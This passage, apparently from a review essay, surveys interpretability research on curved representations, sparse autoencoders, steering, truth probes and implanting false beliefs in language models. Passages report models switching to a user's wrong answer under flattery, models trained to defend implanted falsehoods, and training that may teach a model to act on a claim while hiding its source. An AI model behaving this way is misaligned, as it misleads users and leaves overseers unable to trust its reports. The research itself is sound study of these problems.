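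The researchers then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried other points in the circle's plane in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

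So these models use the circle to tell which day the question names, but not necessarily to find the answer, since Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers instead. Feucht and colleagues found a circle for the starting month throughout that model. At the end of the question, where the answer forms, they didn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

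### How Claude 3.5 Haiku ends a line

A curve is much more important in breaking lines of text, a task that people do by eye. Old emails and source code often have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. The model receives only tokens, which don't come with their lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

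In the paper's main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current line is 42 characters long, ending with "atomic number 13, also called". The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters including the space, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit.

The model first counts the characters since the last line break. Attention heads in its first two layers attend to that break, estimate about four characters per token, and adjust for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them.

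Although the counts lie on a curve, a probe for a single direction could still predict them very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985. That result alone would have suggested that the count was a direction. But a straight line stores 150 values poorly, because either the vectors for high counts must be much longer than those for low ones, or neighbouring counts sit too close together to tell apart. Giving each count a perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A curve through six dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts distinguishable.

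The model then has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores on a second curve at the line-break tokens. An attention head does this by rotating one curve against the other. In a simplified version with a single circle, a count $i$ sits at angle $\omega i$ and a width $k$ at angle $\omega k$. If the head turns the first by $\omega\varepsilon$, the match between them is

$$\cos\big(\omega(i + \varepsilon - k)\big),$$

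which is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the head would respond most strongly at 42 characters in a 50-character line, and at 72 in an 80-character one. If the model stored both quantities on straight lines, the head could only multiply them. The result would keep growing with the count and wouldn't peak near the end of the line.

In Claude, the best-matching directions for character count and line width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 before an attention head rotates them, and almost 1 afterward. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads whose responses peak at different numbers of remaining characters.

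Finally, the model compares the space left with the length of the word it would write next. Late in the network these two quantities vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

To test whether the model uses the first curve, the researchers replaced the activations' position in the six dimensions with the average position for a different count. Doing this in three early layers, on the last two tokens before "aluminum", was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

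The researchers also used the mechanism to design an input that would disrupt the model's prediction. The heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the line's length drew those heads away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. The line break remained the model's top prediction with most of the 180 character pairs they tested, and the most disruptive pairs were mostly associated with code. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar helix of character counts in another model.

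### A fractal map of probabilities

Sometimes theory predicts a shape before anyone looks for it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each move. To predict such a sequence as well as possible, an observer has to keep a probability for each hidden state. If $\eta$ is the current list of probabilities, the new list after token $x$ is

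$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}$ holds the chances of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One simple process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit that is either 0 or 1. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next, followed by a 0. Someone who sees "10" can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both readers should give 0 and 1 even odds for the next digit, but they have different beliefs about where they are in the cycle.

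With three hidden states, every possible list of probabilities is a point in a triangle. For one process the researchers used, the points an ideal observer would visit form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to these points, and the fractal appeared in a two-dimensional plane. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled which point went with which input.

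In a second process, many different beliefs give the same odds for the next token. Distances between beliefs in the model matched the ideal distances well ($R^2$ of 0.95) but matched differences in next-token odds much less well (0.31). The model had therefore kept distinctions it didn't need for predicting the next token.

This evidence comes from probes, so it is weaker than the line-break experiments as evidence that the model uses the map. It is also a mild counterexample to the idea that a concept is a single direction, because the fractal, though intricate, lies in a flat plane, and a direction in that plane gives the probability of each hidden state.

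### How an autoencoder cuts up a curve

Two directions are enough to represent a circle, but a sparse autoencoder is unlikely to learn only those two. Both would have to be active at nearly every point on the circle, and training penalises activity. The penalty is often lower if the autoencoder learns many directions that each cover a short stretch of the circle.

Claude represents its character count along a curve, and Gurnee and colleagues found ten features spread along it, with about two active at a time. One fired between roughly 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. Before they knew this, the researchers had seen dozens of features that were vaguely about line breaks, and reading the texts that activated them didn't reveal how they differed. The features made sense only after the researchers tested them on text with known line widths. Someone reading the feature list would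 see many odd concepts and could miss that they all represent one fairly ordinary quantity.

The features were still useful because they showed the team what to look for. The team had started with probes and made no progress, partly because they were looking for quantities the model didn't represent separately. A description that stops at the features may be true, but it is needlessly complicated, a drawback the team calls a "complexity tax".

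Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this problem in five autoencoder designs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold, in this literature, is a curve or curved surface. In the best case, a small fixed group of entries would span the whole curve. In what they call shattering, each entry covers a separate piece. The real autoencoders fell in between, with many overlapping and partly redundant entries. For calendar years, some entries fired on one year in every ten, and others carried information about the decade. Someone who saw only an entry that fired on years ending in 7 might wrongly conclude that the model represents those years as a special category.

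This may also explain why autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features, since a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. To regroup the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which entries tend to fire together and which tend not to. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. Grouping entries by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked less well. Bhalla and colleagues consider their method a workaround until there are tools that search for curves directly.

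### What defenders of linearity can keep

Each of these shapes fits in a space spanned by a few directions. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense, and *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes curved representations as compatible with both the linear and the superposition hypotheses. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) adds that the days of the week together may form a curve while Monday remains a point that a linear probe can pick out.

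Prieto and colleagues show how ordinary directions could produce the circle. They trained a small autoencoder, like the toy model of superposition, to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. The twelve months formed a circle. The same circle appeared when they analysed the word counts directly, without a network, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. Overlap between features caused errors in the toy model's pentagon, but here it can help. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions overlap, each makes the other easier to reconstruct. On this account, each month has its own direction, and the circle is a by-product of how those directions overlap.

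That explains well where the circle comes from, but not the line-break mechanism, where Claude's comparison of two quantities depends on the curve. The broader defence also requires giving up part of the original hypothesis. Different concepts still add, and a linear probe can still read them, but length along one direction no longer measures strength, because values such as Monday and Thursday don't differ in amount.

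Dan Balsam of Goodfire told The Cognitive Revolution that the new picture generalises the hypothesis rather than repudiating it. On this view, a model is a sparse mixture of small subspaces, and a single direction is the simplest case. This seems right for most of the evidence from transformers. A recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, like an onion, is a better candidate for real non-linearity, and Lee and colleagues include it in their survey.

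A model's representation can also appear nonlinear because researchers are looking for the wrong concept. In Othello-GPT, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy on a disc's colour, but 99% on whether it belonged to the player about to move. Lee and colleagues therefore want any claim about linearity to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the test data.

### Steering round the curve

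If the days of the week lie on a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes near the centre. When the days are evenly spaced, the line's midpoint is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, and no day lies there. Balsam thinks this explains why steering often does nothing when weak and produces gibberish when strong.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested the alternative on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve $s$ through the averages, and compared two routes from a starting point $h_0$ to an end point $h_1$:

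$$\text{straight: } (1-t)h_0 + t h_1, \qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big).$$

In the second formula, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are positions along the curve, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The model's top answer moved through the days in order on the curved route, but on the straight route it jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated word became more likely than any day. The researchers also measured how far the model's answer distributions were from the kinds it produces without steering.

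| Task | Straight route | Curved route |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

They also worked backwards, choosing a natural sequence of answers and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent in much the same way as the fitted curve.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar problem with a model's estimate of a number. Steering the estimate in a straight line from around 300 towards 700 made the model far too uncertain by the time it reached 500, while steering along the curve kept its uncertainty about the same. In experiments on artificial data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that curved steering works better than straight steering when the curvature is high. Straight steering is still a reasonable approximation for many features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering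 Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strongest form of the linear hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, but notes that some features behave like directions over a useful range.

### Telling a curve from a ring of points

A smooth curve fitted through seven weekday averages always looks continuous, because the fitting fills in the gaps. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) proposes two requirements for a true curve and finds that the weekday circle does badly on both: activations between the known points should occur naturally, and moving through these intermediate activations should change the model's behaviour in a way that fits intermediate values of the concept.

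Steering Llama 3.1 8B steadily around the loop of days in layer 2 hardly changed the model's later activity near each day, but changed it quickly between days. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes because they steered at layer 28, where little computation remains before the output to sharpen the differences. Steering at layer 2 on the same questions produced stepwise changes.

Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday, so the gaps between days on the circle might still represent something, such as the time of day. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train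 by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

When a sentence was evenly split between two days, the activation stayed in line with one of them and moved 21–27% closer to the centre, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. In web text, the activations formed seven separate clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of the surrounding words, which shifted all seven days together. Before that, the activations for each day seemed widely scattered, mostly because of this shift.

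They conclude that the model has seven states, one for each day of the week, arranged in a circle. The arrangement is real, since the days are in calendar order, but the arcs between them probably aren't part of the representation. The result of their sensitivity test is less certain than the others, because part of the step pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days. Researchers also don't fully understand why ordinary activations tend to sit where small changes have little effect.

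Separate points may also be unusually easy to find for weekdays, since no day falls between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues suggest trying colours next. Claude's character count already does better on their two requirements. Ordinary text produces counts all along the curve, and probes typically misjudge the count by about five characters, so neighbouring values blur together. Moving the activation to a different count also changes where the model ends the line.

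## Whether knowing and believing are single states

A network can have a feature for bananas and another for yellow without storing the fact that bananas are yellow. In everyday psychology, each belief is one state with several effects, so the same belief lets someone name the colour of bananas and makes them object when told that bananas are red.

### The argument of 1990

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if a certain kind of network is the right model of human memory, people don't have beliefs. They took no position on whether it is the right model.

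"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" starts from the premise that common-sense psychology is a theory, and that it requires beliefs to be separate states, each able to cause behaviour while others stay inactive. If beliefs were not separate, there would be no answer to which of the facts he knew led Inspector Clouseau to conclude that the butler was lying.

They then describe networks that spread each piece of information over many connections and use each connection for many pieces of information. No hidden unit (one between the input and the output) stands for anything in particular. Their argument also requires that such a network be meant as a theory of the mind itself. If it described only the hardware, the mind could still contain separate beliefs, just as a word processor works with sentences although its hardware works with voltages.

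The last premise is that nothing in these networks resembles a belief closely enough to count as one. When people reject a theory, they sometimes still accept that the things it described exist, as astronomers did with the planets after rejecting Ptolemy's account of them. But physicists concluded that caloric, a fluid thought to carry heat, did not exist, because heat is the motion of molecules, which is too unlike a fluid. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs, like caloric, would turn out not to exist, though they admit that nobody has a general rule for deciding such cases.

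Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge whether 16 sentences were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It also correctly judged two sentences it had never seen, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". The network has about 70 weights and biases, and many of them contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored fact that dogs have fur played a part in any particular answer.

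They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and no one difference corresponded to the extra sentence. This comparison proves less than it seems to, because two networks trained separately can differ widely even when they have learned the same things. A more informative test is to add one fact to a trained network and see what changes, as researchers have since done with language models.

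### Whether language models fit the premises

Current language models don't closely fit the description of the 1990 networks, because many of their parts represent something. Beckmann and Queloz describe a stored fact as a learned connection between features, such as one from Michael Jordan to basketball player. In experiments, Shone and Dunlap also found that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represented concepts related to it.

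Ramsey and colleagues conceded that their argument would be "seriously undermined" if someone found a hidden code that stored each proposition separately. They also considered two places where critics thought beliefs might be. The first was the pattern of activations that a sentence produces. They rejected this because activations are brief, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even if they haven't thought about it today. The second was the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern, which they rejected because the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so one can't be active while another is idle.

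Learned connections between features are dispositions of this kind. They are stored in the weights and have an effect only when the right input arrives. But a connection from Michael Jordan to basketball can be active while one from Paris to France is idle, which Ramsey and colleagues said couldn't happen in a network. It is still unclear how cleanly the weights separate one fact from another.

It can also be hard to tell which part of a model produced an answer. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentioned Aunt Sally and later reached the word "Aunt" again. To stop the model from completing the name, they had to interfere with 3–10% of its attention heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that when one head stops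 attending to "Sally", a later head starts to. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that later layers can compensate when researchers remove an earlier one.

There can still be a fact about which part the model used, despite this self-repair. Researchers can freeze the later heads so that they can't take over from the earlier ones, then measure what the earlier ones contribute. This means they can sometimes answer the question about Clouseau for a language model.

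### Bananas and the claim that bananas are yellow

A January 2026 MIT Technology Review article said that Claude uses different mechanisms to handle the statement "bananas are yellow" and the truth of that statement. The example comes from a study in which Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red".

When the model was asked whether a banana is a particular colour, one set of attention heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, responded if the colour suited the banana. These heads led to features for plausible properties and the answer "Yes". Another set, the discordance heads, responded if the colour didn't suit the banana, and led to features for discordant statements and the answer "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the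 colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer to the yellow question changed to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because a claim has to pass several checks before the model answers "Yes", while one clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

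The same heads helped the model judge whether 18 + 5 = 23. It seemed to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart and check whether that matched the 5 in the question. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that it worked out the sum first.

These experiments support a narrower claim than the magazine's. The question already contained a colour, so the model didn't have to supply one, and the researchers didn't compare this circuit with the one that completes "Bananas are". Failing to find a step is also weaker evidence than showing that it is absent, and the researchers call their conclusion preliminary. But they cite work on open models that found separate mechanisms for computing an answer and for checking one.

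People also use shortcuts to check claims. Kamath and colleagues point out that anyone can see without multiplying that 24 × 4 isn't 1,023,331. But it would be odd if a person could recall a fact as simple as the colour of a banana but not check it, or the reverse. If a model recalls and checks facts by different routes, training could improve one ability without changing the other, and a correct answer to one kind of question would be weaker evidence of how the model would answer the other kind.

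### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit that makes the model decline to answer. It is on by default, and features for familiar people and things switch it off. If a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has few facts about the person or thing named, the model may invent an answer.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), researchers used sparse autoencoders to find directions that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. The directions were similar for athletes, films and other types of entity. Steering along them could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew. In a shorter version of the paper, the researchers report that steering could also make the model invent details about unknown entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The directions therefore both reflect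 what the model has read and affect whether it answers.

A model can recognise an entity and still be wrong about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes experiments in which Gemma, a small Google model, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when the prompt was in Arabic, even though its mechanism for recognising entities worked as usual.

Feelings of familiarity also mislead people, and many have started to answer a question about a famous person before finding that they don't know the answer. Folk psychology already distinguishes knowing of someone from knowing things about them, so the finding is compatible with it. But the finding is a reason not to treat a confident answer as a sign that the model has the relevant fact. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews evidence that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be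 correct, but that the confidence they report breaks basic rules of probability.

### What would count as a belief

If a model had one internal signal for whether it takes a claim to be true, researchers could read its beliefs without relying on what it writes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) set four conditions a signal must meet to count as belief-like. It should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know (accuracy). It should respect logical relations, so that a claim and its negation don't both come out true (coherence). It should work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should rely on it when producing answers (use).

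Probes for truth are often accurate, but coherence has been harder to achieve. Levinstein and Herrmann showed earlier that two other researchers' probes, trained on ordinary statements, failed on negated ones. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) that this failure depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onward. But from layers 4 to 10 it got negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards, rating false ones as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

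A simplified model shows how a probe can be so consistently wrong. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an ordinary statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Suppose that truth affects the activation $h$ along two directions:

$$h = \tau g + \tau s\, q.$$

The direction $g$ tracks truth in both kinds of statement, while $q$ reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained on ordinary statements will learn $g + q$. In negated statements, truth lies along $g - q$, and the overlap between the two is

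$$(g + q)\cdot(g - q) = \lVert g \rVert^2 - \lVert q \rVert^2.$$

If $q$ is the longer of the two, the overlap is negative and the probe gets every negated statement backwards. At layer 7, Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated after that. So the early probes were probably detecting something like whether Paris and France go together, before the model had processed the "not".

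Even in the later layers, truth was harder to read when the model had to count or calculate. For example, the truth of statements that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany became readable many layers later than the truth of simple statements about one city. Poulis and colleagues also found that telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction the probe learned, and could make the probe work better on other factual statements. A probe's result therefore depends partly on what the model was doing when it read the statement.

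Models also make mistakes with negation in the text they write. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not", such as Madrid. When a model answers correctly, some of its attention heads and neurons suppress the retrieval of "Madrid" while others promote another capital, such as Paris. People are thought to use the original answer to decide what to exclude. A model that works by suppression could answer correctly without using the fact that Madrid is the capital.

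### One truth signal or many

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B represents different kinds of truth in the same way. They trained probes on five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others, so the model's representations of "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" and "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" have something in common.

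The same probes did little better than chance on flattering lies, scoring about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note in which the user claimed expertise and gave an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

Incorrect labels may explain some of this failure. A sincere person might change their mind if someone with a doctorate in mathematics says that the answer is A, so the model might also have come to treat A as true. However, a probe trained on every kind of example together did well on all of them, including the flattering answers. The activations do distinguish the cases where the model switched, although the difference could reflect deference rather than disbelief.

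*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a problem with probes trained only on cases where a model complies with its instructions. These cases don't separate the truth from the answer that the instructions prescribe, so a probe may track either one. It can then fail elsewhere even though the truth can still be read from the activations. Testing the probe on more cases of the same kind won't show which one it tracks, so researchers need cases where the two differ.

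Comparing the directions of two probes can mislead in a similar way. The usual measure, the cosine, gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by using $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test data, to compare probes $w_A$ and $w_B$:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

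This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. So two probes can look almost unrelated by ordinary cosine similarity and still detect much the same thing.

Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has many truth directions, ranging from ones that work everywhere to ones that work for a single subject. But the general ones did poorly on Herrmann and Levinstein's last condition, that the model use the direction. Steering along a subject-specific direction made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. The model may therefore not use the direction that comes closest to a single sense of truth, and the directions it does use are narrower. These experiments are the best evidence so far that no single direction meets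 all four conditions, though one set of steering experiments can't settle the question.

Post-training also changes how these signals relate. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on the flattering answers in the base 70B model and 0.62 after post-training. The score fell similarly in the 8B model.

### A single degree of belief inferred from behaviour

Models can still behave as if they had single beliefs. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, working out who the werewolf is in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, which included requests for a probability, bets and practical decisions. They assumed that one number $z$, the degree of belief, lay behind all of a model's answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$,

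$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}_j) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each question has its own constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, which stay the same from case to case. The researchers inferred $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked a pair of answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

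Weaker models were much less predictable. Some of their contradictions had a simple explanation, since a model might answer two questions from the same underlying belief but use a different scale in each. For example, a model that gives an event a 60% chance and then refuses a good bet on it may have one belief but understand betting odds poorly.

This is good evidence for a single state in the sense that matters for prediction, but the study covers only questions with two possible answers. It also leaves out the situations in which truth probes fail, such as pressure from a user who claims to be an expert. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that matching internal parts to folk-psychological categories is too fragile by itself, and that such work should start from behaviour. The results on negation support this argument, since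 probes in layers 7 and 20 could give opposite results about what the same model believes.

### Adding one false belief

If beliefs are separate states, it should be possible to add or replace one. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of trying to make Llama 3.3 70B believe false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The first was a persuasive system prompt. The second was AlphaEdit, which makes a targeted change to the weights thought to store a fact. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the claim were true.

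The researchers judged a belief by whether the model used it in related tasks, whether it held up under challenge, and whether the model represented it the way it represents true statements. To test the cake claim, they asked the model for smart oven code and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

AlphaEdit, an editing tool designed for simple facts, did poorly throughout. It often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others. This doesn't prove that facts have no location, because the researchers had to break detailed stories into single sentences to suit the tool. But Peter Hase and colleagues had already found in 2023 that where a fact seemed to be stored didn't predict where editing worked best, so part of a model can matter for recalling a fact without being a good place to edit it.

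When the system prompt stated a false claim, the model used it in related tasks but often dropped it when someone argued against it. Training on invented documents worked much better. Models trained this way usually defended their false beliefs over four rounds of debate, and longer reasoning made little difference. One model considered baking at 350°F or 450°F, noted that 350°F is common advice, and still chose the false answer, 450°F.

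Claims that contradict basic science were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is not obvious whether this model believes the law. It has one state for solving problems and another for finding mistakes, much as the banana study would suggest.

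The probe results also show why one test isn't enough. An ordinary truth probe indicated that the model represented most claims from the system prompt and the invented documents as true, and the original facts as false. Yet the model abandoned the prompted claims when presented with arguments against them. The probe may have detected what the model was treating as true at that moment, which could include claims it was only making as part of a role.

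Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to find any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, such as recent events that could easily have happened. Detection didn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved a claim, because the probe relied partly on how ordinary a text seemed. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages do.

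### Side effects and beliefs on request

A person can forget where the car keys are and forget nothing else. Adding a fact to a language model can have wider effects. Without precautions, the models that Slocum and colleagues trained mentioned their new belief when answering unrelated questions. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports that small models trained on documents about one false fact became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up Ondari River, though their scores on general tests hardly changed.

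This somewhat supports the 1990 argument, since one new fact altered unrelated judgments. But the training method may be the cause. A person who read thousands of articles about something they had never heard of might also become less sure what was real. And folk psychology has always allowed that gaining one belief can change others.

Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in the tag beforehand. They then tested it on new false facts and counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

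When the original model dealt with a false claim, the J-lens showed many words such as "false" and "incorrect" in its middle layers. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false claims as for true ones, so it didn't seem to be privately rejecting what it wrote. But when a user pushed back, it gave up these beliefs more readily than a model trained on documents about the one fact.

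The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag. The success rate rose again, and on some tests it nearly matched training on a single fact. But this reward was almost the same as their main measure of belief, so Sutradhar and Roger warn that the measure became harder to trust. The model may have learned to believe the claims more deeply, or only to stop mentioning their source.

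### Whether people do any better

People show much of this patchiness too. Ramsey and colleagues themselves note that someone can search the bedroom for keys they have long believed are in the refrigerator. Smolin and Wilder similarly note that people's stated probabilities also break the rules of probability, and that the wording of a question affects people's choices. If such lapses don't show that people lack beliefs, they can't show that models lack them.

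The comparison with people has limits. A person who finds the keys in the refrigerator usually realises that they knew all along, and the belief then guides everything they do. But the model with the false law of gravity went on using it in one task and rejecting it in another. Models also make errors where people rarely do. Few adults would answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, and those who did would probably correct themselves at once.

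Some philosophers deny that folk psychology includes any claims about how the mind works inside. Radu Bogdan (1993), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, describes folk psychology as a social practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people that does not assume any particular cognitive architecture. Frances Egan argues in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that a science can fail to support everyday categories without showing that they are false. For example, tables exist even though quantum physics has no category for them.

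Under both replies, we can still use the word "belief" for people and for models, but neither reply justifies every inference people draw from it. If a friend knows a bridge is closed, we can reasonably expect them to avoid it, mention it to others and object if someone says it is open. With a model, each of these expectations needs to be checked separately.

### What "the model knows" can still mean

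Saying that a model knows something works best as a prediction about a stated range of tasks. For example, saying that a capable model knows a patient is at high risk is useful if one degree of belief predicts its advice, its bets and its stated probability. Smolin and Wilder found that it largely does. The prediction becomes less reliable as the task moves from using a fact to criticising it or defending it against an expert.

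"The model knows who this is" should mean only that the model recognises the name. Saying that it knows the person's work or birthplace needs separate evidence, because the circuit that lets the model answer responds to the familiarity of the name.

Researchers can also say that a model knows its own answer is false, provided they have tested the internal signal they rely on in the same sort of situation. A probe trained on plain facts is poor evidence about a model that is agreeing with a user, and a probe from an early layer may classify true statements as false and false ones as true. The evidence would be strongest if the signal stayed accurate across situations and layers, and intervening on it changed what the model does.

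The least supported use of "know" treats knowledge as an object stored in a particular place in the network. People who say that a model "knows" how to make a dangerous chemical often ask where that knowledge is so they can delete it. Removing the part that looks relevant may fail because later parts compensate or because the model can reach the same fact by another route. If the model does stop answering, it may have lost only the ability to answer that kind of question.

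## Whether a goal can be found inside a network

Someone who wants to catch the last train might run for it, take a taxi or cut a conversation short, and people would explain all three actions by the same goal. In everyday psychology, a goal is a single state that represents some end, lasts from one situation to the next, and leads to different actions depending on what stands in the way. If a network had such a state, researchers might be able to find it, work out which end it represented, and predict what the model would do in untested situations.

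A model might look as if it has a goal for at least three other reasons. The goal might be a trait of a character that the model simulates, as the persona selection model suggests. What looks like one goal might be a collection of separate tendencies, each triggered by certain features of the situation. Or the model might form a new goal each time it plans and keep it only while it is useful.

| Account | What researchers should find inside | What the model should do in a new situation |
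|---|---|---|
| Everyday goal | One lasting state that represents the end | Pursue the same end by whatever means are available |
| Trait of a character | A representation of a kind of character, which affects answers on many topics | Act as that kind of character would |
| Tendencies set off by context | Several mechanisms, active in different situations | Behave differently depending on which mechanisms the situation activates |
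| End worked out afresh | A temporary representation that appears during planning | Pursue whatever the prompt seems to ask for |

These accounts can be combined. For example, a simulated character could work out a new end for each task.

### A network that sometimes goes for the cheese

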